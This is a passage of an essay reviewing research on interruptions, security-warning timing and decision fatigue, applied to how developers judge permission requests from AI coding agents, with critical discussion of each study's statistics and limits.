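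The students also made more errors after longer interruptions, going to the wrong next step 2% of the time after the shortest ones and 10% after those of 38 or 58 seconds. This result comes from only 11 students.

In another experiment, 36 students were interrupted for 3, 8 or 13 seconds, and the difficulty of the interruption varied by group. One group looked at a blank screen, another followed the aeroplane, and the third heard a series of letters and said whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet.

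| Interrupting task | Average resumption lag | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| None (blank screen) | 1.3 seconds | 2% |
| Following an aeroplane | 1.6 seconds | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.8 seconds | 6% |

The lag also grew faster with the length of the interruption when the interrupting task was comparing letters. Monk and colleagues suggest that this task prevented *rehearsal*, or thinking about the suspended goal during the interruption. In the worked example, if the developer spends one of the 40 seconds thinking about the invoice bug, *n* rises to 30 and the goal's activation on their return is 1.53 instead of 1.13. Hodgetts and Jones also found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions.

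The results don't show whether people forget because time passes or because new goals compete with the old ones. A longer interruption brings more of both, and Monk and colleagues accept that competition between goals is a strong cause of forgetting. Either way, reading an approval request properly is a longer and more demanding interruption than clicking through it. A company that judged its prompts by how fast users got back to work would therefore favour prompts that users click through without reading.

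### Losing one's place

Even a three-second interruption can make people lose their place. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reported two experiments with 300 students. Each letter of the word UNRAVEL stood for a decision, and the students had to make the seven decisions in order, repeatedly. For example, at U they said whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Every display allowed all seven decisions, so the students had to remember which one came next.

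After every six decisions on average, they had to type either two letters or four characters into a box before carrying on.

| Average length of interruption | Wrong step on the first decision afterwards | Wrong step on later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |

The interruptions did not affect the other kind of error, in which students were on the right step but gave the wrong answer. Students could still tell red from yellow as well as before, but they were more likely to judge the colour when they should have been judging something else. After the shorter interruptions, they weren't measurably slower, so an experiment that recorded only resumption lags would have found no harm from those interruptions.

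Memory fading over time can't fully explain these errors, because a 2.8-second interruption lasted about as long as one ordinary decision, and people usually kept their place from one decision to the next. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step brings the next to mind, and that an interruption prevents this by moving attention elsewhere.

Most earlier experiments found that people resumed more slowly after an interruption but did not make more errors. Altmann and colleagues point out that many of those tasks had more informative displays, which may have let people take time to work out where they had been. A developer with their code on the screen is probably closer to that situation. A reviewer working through a mental list of safety checks is more like the students, because nothing on the screen shows which checks they have done.

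### Fast resumption and mistakes

The office workers in Tanaka and colleagues' study resumed work fastest after the interruptions they minded most, so a short lag may be a sign of hurry. Two experiments in *Recovering from an interruption* (2013) support this. Participants were doing a routine data-entry task and were interrupted to do mental arithmetic.

In the first experiment, some participants lost more time than others when they made a mistake in the data entry. Those who stood to lose more time resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that taking longer to resume made them more accurate, because they may also have been concentrating harder.

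The second experiment controlled the time directly by locking the data-entry task for ten seconds after the arithmetic. People then made significantly fewer errors when they resumed. This is better evidence that time itself helps, presumably because people use it to recall where they were. A short resumption lag therefore isn't always desirable.

But waiting ten seconds after each of 50 permission prompts would add more than eight minutes. A long wait can also cause a new interruption. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues made people pause before they could confirm data they had entered. Brief pauses encouraged people to check their entries, while longer ones encouraged them to switch to another task.

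Locking the invoice code for a few seconds after the developer answers a request would protect the code. Disabling the "allow" button for a moment would instead give the developer time to read the request, though they might spend that time looking at something else.

### Interrupted nurses

Unlike mistakes in these laboratory tasks, mistakes in hospitals can have serious consequences. Researchers at two teaching hospitals in Sydney watched 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 drugs to 720 patients, and compared what they saw with the patients' charts. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010) reported that each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less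 likely to make clinical errors.

The study can't show that the interruptions caused the errors, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A complicated prescription or an understaffed ward could lead to more of both. A drug that takes longer to prepare also leaves more time for interruptions and errors. The link held regardless of the nurse's characteristics and the hospital, but differences between patients or prescriptions could still explain it.

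The raw counts are also less striking than the headline figure. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 507 of the 2,005 cases without an interruption (25.3%) and, by subtraction from the totals, in 560 of the 2,266 cases with one (24.7%). The raw rate was 38.9% in cases with three interruptions, but those may also have been the slowest and most complicated cases. The study is a good reason to worry about repeated interruptions in real work, but weak evidence that a single interruption does harm.

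### From one agent's request to another's

None of these studies used approval requests, so applying their findings to reviewers is an inference. The findings fit best when one agent's request interrupts a person who is reviewing another's, because the interrupted task is then a judgement with several parts.

Suppose the developer opens `setup.py` to check what it installs, which files it changes and whether it sends data anywhere. They have checked only what it installs when a second agent, working on the company's website, asks to delete some old test accounts. The developer returns to the script forty seconds later.

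After an interruption, a reviewer might repeat a check or skip one. Repeating a check wastes a little time, but skipping one could let a dangerous command through. After 4.4-second interruptions in the UNRAVEL task, students who were off by one step had repeated a step more often than they had skipped one. If reviewers behave similarly, most slips of this kind would be harmless. But the students all knew the task's fixed order, whereas a reviewer may choose checks as they go.

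The design of approval prompts could make the problem worse. According to Altmann and Trafton, a cue works best when people associate it with few other goals. Permission prompts tend to look alike, so the developer associates the window and its two buttons with every earlier request as much as with the current one. A better cue would be specific to the request, such as the name of the task or a mark beside the last line the developer had read in the script.

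They might also forget to return. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009), in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks*, argue that people fail to resume tasks partly because new demands arrive as soon as an interruption ends, leaving them little chance to notice reminders. A developer who has dealt with the website may find a third request waiting and forget the first. The first agent then sits idle, which delays its work but doesn't cause a wrong approval.

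Some findings suggest that interruptions may do less harm. The students in the UNRAVEL task judged each item as accurately as before, provided they were on the right step. An interruption might therefore do little harm when a request needs only one check and all the relevant facts are on the screen. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall harm to the outcome when people were interrupted while making a choice. Its results fit the idea that people remember part of what they learned before the interruption and combine it with what they learn afterwards. That may be enough for many choices, but a reviewer who forgets a single line of a script may misjudge whether it is safe.

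It is harder to predict how interruptions affect someone who supervises a dozen agents. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance in interrupted and uninterrupted multistep tasks*, describe earlier findings on interruption frequency as inconsistent. Several studies found that frequent interruptions made people slower to resume and more prone to error. But Monk (2004) found that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they had learned to rehearse.

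The simplest precaution is to hold the second agent's request until the developer has answered the first, unless the second is urgent. Software can detect exactly when the developer answers a request, but it has difficulty detecting breakpoints in the developer's own work.

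## Security warnings shown at busy and idle moments

Browser warnings resemble approval requests. They usually arrive while a person is doing something else and ask for a decision, and a wrong answer can do harm. In 2004, the security researcher Ka-Ping Yee argued that prompts in the middle of a task teach people to dismiss them quickly and carelessly. There was little evidence for this until Jenkins and colleagues ran two experiments in which they varied when a message appeared and recorded how people responded.

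### What the two models of interference predict

The capacity-sharing and bottleneck models of dual-task interference both predict that a person in the middle of a task will handle a message badly, because the person must either split a limited capacity between the two or deal with them one at a time.

The models make slightly different predictions for a message that appears just after a task ends. Under capacity sharing, the task no longer takes up capacity the person needs for the message. The bottleneck model predicts a small drop in performance, because the person still has to switch from the task to the message, and people tend to be slower and make more mistakes right after a switch. The drop should be larger in the middle of a task, when the person may switch back and forth several times.

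### Judging warnings with a number in mind

In the first experiment, 24 people learned a list of permissions that a browser extension might ask for, and which of them were malicious. They had to sort the whole list correctly in a quiz before they could start. They then saw warnings like the ones Google's Chrome browser shows before it installs an extension. They had about seven seconds per warning to reject it if it listed a malicious permission and accept it otherwise.

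Everyone judged 18 warnings in each of three conditions, in random order, while lying in a brain scanner:

- **During the memory task.** A seven-digit code appeared for five seconds and then disappeared. The person judged a warning while remembering the code, and afterwards tried to pick the code out from among five others.
- **After the memory task.** The person memorised the code, held it in mind for about seven seconds and picked it out. Only then did the warning appear.
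- **Warning alone.** There was no code to remember.

| When the warning appeared | Wrong answers | Average per person, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| During the memory task | 22.92% | 4.1 |
| After the memory task | 8.80% | 1.6 |
| Alone | 7.41% | 1.3 |

People made more than twice as many mistakes while holding the code in mind. They had all passed the quiz, so most of these mistakes probably came from failing to use what they knew. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so any harm from switching tasks was too small for the experiment to detect.

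The statistical test treated all 432 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from only 24 people. This can make a result look more certain than it is. But in an earlier pilot with 33 online workers, the researchers used a method that accounts for repeated answers from the same person. The workers got 37% of the warnings wrong during the memory task, 23% after it and 18% with no memory task. The error rate during the task was again significantly higher than the other two.

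A bigger problem for studying approvals is that Jenkins and colleagues reported a single figure for all wrong answers, combining malicious extensions that people accepted with harmless ones they rejected. Suppose that nine of the 18 warnings were for malicious extensions and a person got four wrong. They would have caught five of the nine malicious extensions (56%) if all four mistakes were acceptances, but all nine if the mistakes were rejections. The experiment shows that busy people judge less accurately, but it doesn't show how many more dangerous requests they approve.

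The paper also doesn't report how well people remembered the codes. They may have neglected the warnings to keep the codes in mind, or they may have done badly at both tasks.

### What the brain scans add

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The researchers focused mainly on the medial temporal lobe, which people rely on to recall learned facts. They expected that holding the code in mind would make it harder to recall which permissions were malicious.

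Activity in this region was lower when people judged a warning during the memory task than when they judged one alone. People whose activity fell further tended to show a larger rise in mistakes, and the change in activity accounted for 27% of the variation between people in that rise. This fits the idea that busy people recalled less of the list. Clicking the wrong button in a hurry would not obviously explain why the two changes went together.

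But 24 people is a small sample for a correlation. The correlation's strength here was about 0.52, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.76, so the change in brain activity might account for as little as 2% of the variation in mistakes or as much as 58%. The researchers also measured the difference in activity within clusters they had selected for showing a difference, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

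The paper also compares brain activity in the busy condition with activity in the condition where the warning came later. For the later condition, however, it uses the seconds when people were holding the code in memory and had no warning to judge, so the comparison doesn't show how the brain handled the same warning at two different moments. The paper also describes activity after the memory task as comparable to activity with the warning alone, but only because the difference was not significant, which is weak evidence of similarity in so small a group.

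The scans also don't show whether people couldn't recall the list or didn't try. People who expected to go straight back to the code may have held back effort, which would also reduce activity. The distinction matters for prompt design because stating which server the agent is working on could help a developer who can't recall it, but a developer who is putting in as little effort as possible may not read that line either.

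The difference in mistakes stands without the scans, and it is the stronger result.

### One message at nine moments

The second experiment was closer to ordinary computer use. Jenkins and colleagues hired 856 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them a dollar each to help build an archive of videos. The participants watched a 30-second commercial, entered its address on another website and summarised it in at least 25 words. They then waited ten seconds while the site appeared to process the video, and copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid.

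Each person saw a copy of a real message from the Chrome Cleanup Tool, which asked for permission to remove unwanted software and restore the browser's settings. The message stayed on the screen until the person answered it or closed the page. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see it at one of nine moments, with about 95 people for each. Chrome's security engineers helped to choose five moments when people were likely to be free. The other four fell in the middle of an activity.

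| When the message appeared | Kind of moment | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| While a page was loading | Wait | 22.11% |
| While the site processed the video | Wait | 24.47% |
| After the video | Between tasks | 43.75% |
| When the first page opened | Between tasks | 44.79% |
| On moving to a different website | Between tasks | 46.32% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | Busy | 74.47% |
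| While typing the summary | Busy | 77.89% |
| During the video | Busy | 79.38% |
| While transferring the confirmation code | Busy | 87.23% |

People ignored the message less often at each of the five free moments than at any of the four busy ones, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The busy moments did not differ reliably from one another, so the order of the last four rows may be due to chance.

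People were also significantly less likely to ignore the message during a wait than at a boundary between tasks (about 23% compared with 45%). This is surprising because the research on breakpoints recommends interrupting at boundaries. It also seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which people judged warnings almost as well after the memory task as with no memory task.

The design of the first experiment may explain this. After picking out the code, people had nothing to do until the warning was over, so "after the task" was effectively a wait. On the web, a boundary between tasks passes quickly, and people who arrive at a new site are already looking for the box where they should paste the address. While a page loads, they can't start anything on it yet. People may also have noticed the message more easily on an empty screen.

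The exact percentages depend partly on the task's design. If a message appeared just as a person was about to close the window, they may have closed both together, and this would count as ignoring the message. The researchers adjusted for how long the message was visible, but the adjustment is imperfect because answering a message also removes it from the screen.

The result suggests that an agent might do better to ask the developer for approval while tests are running than just after the developer saves a fix. However, the developer would need to be able to decide before the tests finish. Deciding whether to run a clean-up tool takes a few seconds, but opening and reading `setup.py` could take several minutes, by which time the tests would be over. The agent could also ask while the developer is waiting for it, but many developers do other work during that time.

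### Ignoring a message and misjudging it

The table doesn't show how carefully people would judge approval requests, because Jenkins and colleagues counted a message as heeded if the person clicked either button, even without reading it. They had good reason to count both buttons, since some people in a pilot had dismissed the message because they suspected it was malware, which is a thoughtful response.

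If a developer ignores an approval request, the agent usually sits idle, which is slow but safe. The dangerous outcome is clicking "allow" without reading, which the second experiment would have recorded as a success. The drop from 87% to 22% in ignored messages therefore doesn't directly measure the catch rate. Careless approvals could even increase, if some people who would ignore a request while busy click through it without reading when they are free.

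The clean-up message could also wait without much harm, and the researchers recommend better timing only for messages of this kind. Many approval requests can wait too, though the agent may sit idle in the meantime. Others can't, such as a request to shut down a faulty program that is charging customers twice. For urgent requests like this, the results are mostly useful as a warning that busy people will handle them badly.

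Each person in the second experiment saw the message only once, so habituation played no part. The first experiment is closer to working with a coding agent. It showed 54 warnings in about an hour, which Jenkins and colleagues list as unrealistic because hardly anyone sees so many browser warnings of the same type, but a developer whose agent asks for approval before every command might see that many requests.

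Neither experiment used a message related to the person's task. A seven-digit code doesn't help anyone judge a browser extension, but a developer working in the same files as the agent can use what they already have in mind. The developer also has to work out what a script will do, while the right answers in the first experiment came from a memorised list. That takes more thought, so being busy might harm their judgement more, but it also gives them more chances to find the answer on the screen.

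### Mouse movements as a sign of thought

The second experiment does contain some indirect evidence of how carefully people answered, because its software recorded the path of the mouse pointer. People who want to get rid of a message tend to move the pointer faster and in a straighter line to the button than people who are reading and thinking. A program can measure both the pointer's speed and how far its path strays from a straight line.

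People who answered at free moments moved more slowly and strayed further than those who answered at busy ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people thought more about the message at free moments. If so, better timing improved both the number and the quality of the answers.

The comparison covers only the 380 people who answered the message, 77 of whom saw it at a busy moment. Those 77 were the fifth of the busy group who did not ignore it, so they may differ from the rest. They may have been unusually conscientious, in which case the true difference is larger than it looks. Or they may have been the most annoyed by the message and clicked quickly to clear it off the video.

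The pointer movements might also reflect what people were already doing with the mouse. A person waiting for a page can let the pointer drift without reading anything, and a person about to close a window is already moving it fast. The experiment did not test whether people who moved slowly remembered more of the message or made a better choice.

*Not Now*, an earlier workshop paper by Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015), proposed mouse tracking as a measure of dual-task interference, along with movement and location data on phones. A company could try mouse tracking with approval requests if users answer them with a mouse. Many coding agents run in a text window where the user answers by pressing a key, so the software could record only how long the answer took.

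### Fake updates in the middle of a memory task

According to *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), a press release from BYU, where most of the researchers worked, the developers of the Chrome Cleanup Tool added better timing to their list of planned changes, but this was not a test of the change. Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, though later studies have looked at related questions.

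The closest of these studies, *Press accept to update now* (Williams, Morgan and Joinson, 2017), measured whether people accepted the right messages. Eighty-seven students memorised strings of nine letters and numbers. In nine of the 36 rounds, a pop-up appeared just before they could write the string down, and they had to accept or decline a software update. The experimenter had told them that the updates mattered as much as the memory task.

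Three of the nine updates looked genuine, three were fakes that imitated a known source but contained a spelling error and a wrong web address, and three named no sender. All nine called for urgent action. After the memory task, the students saw the same messages again in a questionnaire, which asked, with no time limit, whether they would normally accept each one and why.

The refusals can be calculated from the average number of messages students accepted. They are catch rates in the first two rows and refusals of harmless messages in the last.

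| Kind of update | Refused during the memory task | Refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no named sender | 44% | 73% |
| Fake, imitating a known source | 37% | 45% |
| Genuine | 34% | 28% |

During the memory task, the students refused fakes only slightly more often than genuine updates. Afterwards, they were much better at spotting the fakes with no sender. The change for the imitations was not statistically significant, and students still accepted more than half of them even with unlimited time. The result for imitations is the less encouraging one for approval requests, because a request from the user's own agent always comes from a source the user knows.

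The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from asking at a less busy moment. The questionnaire always came second, it had no time limit, and having to give a reason may have made students suspicious. Students also reported what they would normally do rather than actually doing it. Any of these differences could have raised the catch rate even if the students had been just as busy as before.

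In the questionnaire, students who said they knew more about scammers' techniques accepted fewer of the imitations. During the memory task, this link was weaker and not statistically significant. Similarly, in the first experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people knew which permissions were malicious but used that knowledge less well when they were busy. The weaker link suggests that training alone might not protect someone who answers requests in the middle of other work, but a difference between two correlations in 87 people is weak evidence.

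The pattern was similar among older adults. Morgan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Older Adult Susceptibility to Fraudulent Computer Pop-Up Interruptions*, found that older adults accepted more than 70% of the fake messages during the memory task and about 80% of the genuine updates. Both rates were about ten percentage points higher than the students', even though the older adults spent longer looking at the messages. In the second phase they did about as well as the students. This supports the earlier result, but the study used the same method and has the same weaknesses.

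### Asking when the request makes sense

Phone apps also have to decide when to ask for permission, for instance to use the camera or read the user's contacts. They usually ask either when the app first opens or when the user reaches a feature that needs the permission. The user may be just as busy in the second case, but can see what the request is for.

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested the timing of app permission requests with 473 people and working imitations of 30 apps. Each person used four apps. Two asked for permission at the start and two asked in context, and one app in each pair explained why it needed the permission.

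The odds that people granted a permission were 1.48 times as high when the request came in context as when it came at the start. An explanation raised the odds by a factor of 2.73. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that people would grant 74% of requests made at the start without an explanation, and 92% of those made in context with one.

The experiment measured approval rates and had no right answers, so the increase could mean that people made better decisions or that they became easier to persuade. Elbitar and colleagues also asked people how well informed they felt. When requests had no explanation, people felt better informed if the request came in context, but timing made no significant difference when there was an explanation. People could feel informed without having read the message, though. When the researchers asked them to recall the explanations, only 49% of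 the answers were even partly correct.

This suggests that the developer's agent should ask to run `setup.py` when it reaches the installation step and include a sentence about what the script will change. Asking for every permission at the start would spare the developer later interruptions, but they would have to judge each request before seeing why the agent needed it. If the prompt explains the purpose well, the agent might be able to ask earlier without the developer feeling less informed.

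Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in whether people granted a permission, far more than the timing of the request did. Elbitar and colleagues therefore propose that phones let each user choose when apps request permissions.

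## Coding assistants that speak up after a commit

A coding assistant could also choose when to interrupt, but commercial ones don't seem to do this yet. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) compared what companies had published about five coding agents and found no description of an agent weighing how disruptive an interruption would be to the developer. The evidence comes from prototypes, most of which offered help rather than asking for permission. Developers can ignore an offer of help without consequence, which isn't true of an approval request.

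### Why a commit marks the end of a piece of work

To make a commit in a version-control system such as Git, programmers select the changes they want to record and describe them in a line or two, such as "fix wrong date on invoices". Half a fix is awkward to describe, so people tend to commit when a piece of work is complete. A commit doesn't always mean the work is finished, though, since some people also commit unfinished work to back it up before they go home.

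But software can detect a commit exactly, whereas Oasis had to guess at breakpoints.

### Offers at three moments

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested this moment against two others for *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. They added a feature to Fleet, a code editor made by the software company JetBrains, that suggested ways to improve the quality of the user's code. It made an offer in three situations:

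- **After a commit.** A pop-up in the corner of the screen offered to review the changes.
- **After an unclear instruction.** The developer had asked the AI to edit some code, and a language model judged the request too vague, for example because it asked for a fix without describing the error.
- **After a declined edit.** The developer had turned down a change proposed by the AI, and the assistant offered an explanation or an alternative.

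Fifteen professional developers used the feature for five days while doing their normal work. The software recorded whether they opened, dismissed or ignored each of 229 offers.

| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | 48% |
| After an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% | 69% |

People actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one participant said these felt like advertising. They dismissed only 23% of the offers that followed an unclear instruction and ignored 31%. One developer said the offers after commits were appealing because people were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code".

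With only 35 unclear instructions, the difference between 46% and 52% could easily be chance. A gap as wide as the one between commits and declined edits would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if every offer were independent. But the offers came from just 18 computers, so a few keen users could account for many of the 155 commits.

The number of computers in use also fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues found that people's responses stayed stable over the five days and took this as a sign that repetition had not reduced their interest. But those who disliked the offers may have stopped using the feature. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that acceptance rates can change because an intervention improved people's judgement or because it annoyed some of them into leaving.

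JetBrains also had a stake in the result. It makes the editor and supported the research, and it employed two of the four researchers. The seven developers who tried an early version were its employees, and the 15 in the field study came from its research panel and already used its AI assistant. People who had never chosen such a tool might have opened fewer offers, whenever they appeared.

### Six rules for stepping in

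An earlier laboratory study compared more moments for an agent to step in. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues asked 18 computer science students to write three small programs, such as a budget tracker. For two of the programs, an AI agent could send messages or edit the code without being asked. It considered doing so whenever the student did one of six things.

| What the student did | What happened |
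|---|---|
| Pasted in several lines of code | 73% of interventions led to engagement |
| Wrote a comment in the code | 69% led to engagement, but some students found the help intrusive |
| Ran the program | 67% led to engagement |
| Finished a block of code, such as a loop | Students ignored about half |
| Did nothing for 30 seconds | Students said they were usually thinking |
| Kept some code selected for 15 seconds | Some students selected code out of habit, to focus their own attention |

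The agent stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, for instance by replying or using the agent's code. They ignored or didn't notice 34.7%. The remaining 12.1% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to deal with the agent, found it unhelpful, and dismissed the message or undid the change.

The agent's messages at the end of a block of code worked poorly, even though research on breakpoints might suggest that this boundary between two steps is a good time to interrupt. Part of the problem was the content of the messages. Many only acknowledged that the student had finished the block and offered more help. The boundary was also very small. The software detected it when the student stopped indenting lines, which in Python ends a loop or a function, and a programmer who has just closed a loop often knows what the next line will be. Laboratory experiments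 had already found that interruptions at such fine breakpoints are more disruptive than those between whole tasks.

The rule about idle time failed for a different reason. Pu and colleagues had assumed that students who stopped typing were stuck or under little mental load. Students said that they were often working out a design or a problem, and that they would rather ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve it. This is compatible with Jenkins and colleagues' finding that people are receptive while a page loads, because those people are waiting for the computer, whereas someone who has stopped typing may be concentrating.

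### The moment or the message

In both studies, the event that triggered the assistant's message also determined its content. When a student's program failed, the agent could see the error and offer to fix it. When a developer had just rejected an AI edit, the assistant offered more AI edits. People might have responded the same way if those messages had arrived ten minutes later.

In Fleet, the offers also appeared in different places. The one after a commit appeared in the corner of the screen, while the other two appeared in the code near the cursor. The review after a commit also concerned the changes the developer had just committed. If the developer in the running example commits the invoice fix and the agent then asks to run `setup.py` on another server, the request also follows a commit but concerns a different job. The field study can't show whether people would welcome that request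 as readily.

To separate the moment from the message, researchers would have to show the same message at moments chosen at random. Neither study did this.

### Changing only the timing

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) studied an assistant that proposed code as the programmer typed in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*. They changed only how long it waited before showing a suggestion. Nine developers used it in three successive phases, each lasting at least two weeks.

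| Wait before a suggestion | Accepted | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed, between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adjusted to the developer's recent responses | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Nobody can read a suggestion in 0.3 seconds, so judging by the last column, a short wait seems to have given more people a chance to look. However, the phases ran in a fixed order, and the developers may have changed their habits over the two months. A wait also lets the programmer type more, which can give the model more context and improve the suggestion.

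Al Awad and colleagues caution that acceptance doesn't prove a suggestion was useful, and they did not check whether the accepted code was correct. They counted instant rejections but not instant acceptances, although the software timed both kinds of decision. For approval requests, the number of instant acceptances would be more important.

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) did measure correct answers. Thirty-two people took a general-knowledge quiz while sensors tracked their mouse movements and the sweat on their fingers. When these signs of strain passed a threshold, a pop-up offered an explanation from a language model. The system adjusted the threshold after each question. Under the main rule, it offered help more readily if the person had just got a question wrong without help. A second rule reversed the adjustments, and a third made them at random.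 Everyone used all three rules, in random order.

People answered 62% of questions correctly under the main rule, 51% under the reversed rule and 55% under the random one, with the same model helping each time. The differences were statistically significant. But people also accepted more help under the main rule, on about ten of the 20 questions compared with six or seven under the others, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of help rather than its timing. The rule also relied on knowing whether each answer was right, which an agent waiting for approval can't know. The people were answering a quiz with the AI's help, whereas a reviewer has to judge the AI's own proposal.

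### Why receptiveness is not careful judgement

Opening a message is only the first step in judging it. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous requests after commits and 100 after declined edits, and the developer opens 52 of the first group and 31 of the second, as the field study's rates predict. Requests the developer doesn't open are not approved. If the developer approves half of those opened after a commit but only a third of those opened after a declined edit, 26 dangerous actions go ahead in the first case and about 10 in the second. These approval rates are invented, and there is no evidence that people are more careless after a commit, but a high rate of engagement can't rule it out.

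Participants in the field study often opened the assistant's offers, though only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Kuo and colleagues did not collect participants' code, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell whether those who accepted a suggestion had chosen well.

They also timed how long people took to respond to a suggestion. The average was 45.4 seconds when the assistant had started the conversation and 101.4 seconds when the developer had asked for help. Kuo and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. The comparison has several weaknesses:

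- It includes only responses that ended in "Accept" or "Copy", so it shows nothing about how long people took to reject a suggestion.
- Of the suggestions people had asked for, 42% were example snippets, which they had to adapt themselves, compared with 15% of the unrequested ones. Most of the rest were patches that the editor could apply directly.
- Developers may ask for help mainly with harder problems.
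- The statistical test is designed for matched pairs, such as two times from the same person, but the researchers drew 33 times at random from each group.

The comparison is also between offered and requested help, rather than between two moments. Even a fair comparison would not show whether people read faster because they understood more or because they checked less. Students in the study by Pu and colleagues also spent less time on each response when the agent could take the initiative, about 19 seconds compared with 34.5. Yet some said they understood less of the resulting code, and one said that it "looks very convincing".

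*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, measured whether people found mistakes. It had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

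People found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, such as reading the code or running an example. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, like asking the agent to look over its own work, and in five cases people produced a result that exposed the fault but did not recognise it. By a measure of engagement, most of these people would have counted as attentive.

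When people missed a fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reading leads to better judgement, but it does make finishing quickly a poor sign of good judgement. People who resolved the fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, which fits what the students had said about thinking during idle periods. An agent that interrupts whenever someone stops typing could therefore disrupt a careful review.

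The experiment varied what happened just before the agent asked for attention, but not when it asked. In two other tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, so everyone could see that something was wrong. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds for approvals, the developer would check `setup.py` more carefully just after another of the agent's commands had failed than after one had gone smoothly. Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. The one-of-11 figure comes from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about 40% both before and after a visible failure.

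## Parole hearings and drug approvals: decisions late in a session or near a deadline

Researchers have studied hundreds of decisions by parole judges and drug regulators, whose job is to approve or refuse requests. Some of their decisions come late in a long series or close to a deadline, conditions that short experiments rarely cover. A developer might face both, at the fortieth permission prompt of the day or when hoping to finish before going home.

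### Parole rulings between meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average and sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted early release, while others wanted a change to the terms of their parole or imprisonment. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

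Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to almost zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more generous at the start than at the end. The decline remained when the researchers took account of the crime's severity, the time served, earlier imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

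Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings wore the judges down and led them to choose the easier option more often, an effect psychologists call *decision fatigue*. Refusing seems to have been easier because it left the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, with written verdicts of 90 words, while unfavourable ones took 5.2 minutes, with verdicts of 47 words. The number of cases a judge had heard also predicted the rulings better than the time elapsed, although the two were so closely correlated that it is hard to separate them.

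The researchers did not measure fatigue, and they couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood helped after a break. They also counted postponements as refusals, and postponements made up 48% of that category. A judge who puts off a difficult case for a month isn't necessarily judging it badly.

### Which prisoners came last

The explanation works only if prisoners who appeared late in a session had cases as strong as those of prisoners who appeared early. In a reply the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed that the cases were equally strong. Chatziathanasiou (2022) describes in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* how they reanalysed the data, collected more and interviewed people who worked at the hearings.

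They reported that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners win less often, so the share of favourable rulings would fall towards the end of a session even if the judges never tired. Lawyers with several clients could also choose the order of their cases and might have put the strongest first.

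Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation, that few lawyers had several clients, and that the order of cases did not depend on the prison. But Chatziathanasiou points out that they had data on the prison for only five of the 50 days, and that they did not report how much the decline shrank once they included lawyers in the analysis.

Accounts of how the order of cases came about also conflict. Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, which can't explain the place of a prisoner who had no lawyer. Officials later said the prison service had set the order at random.

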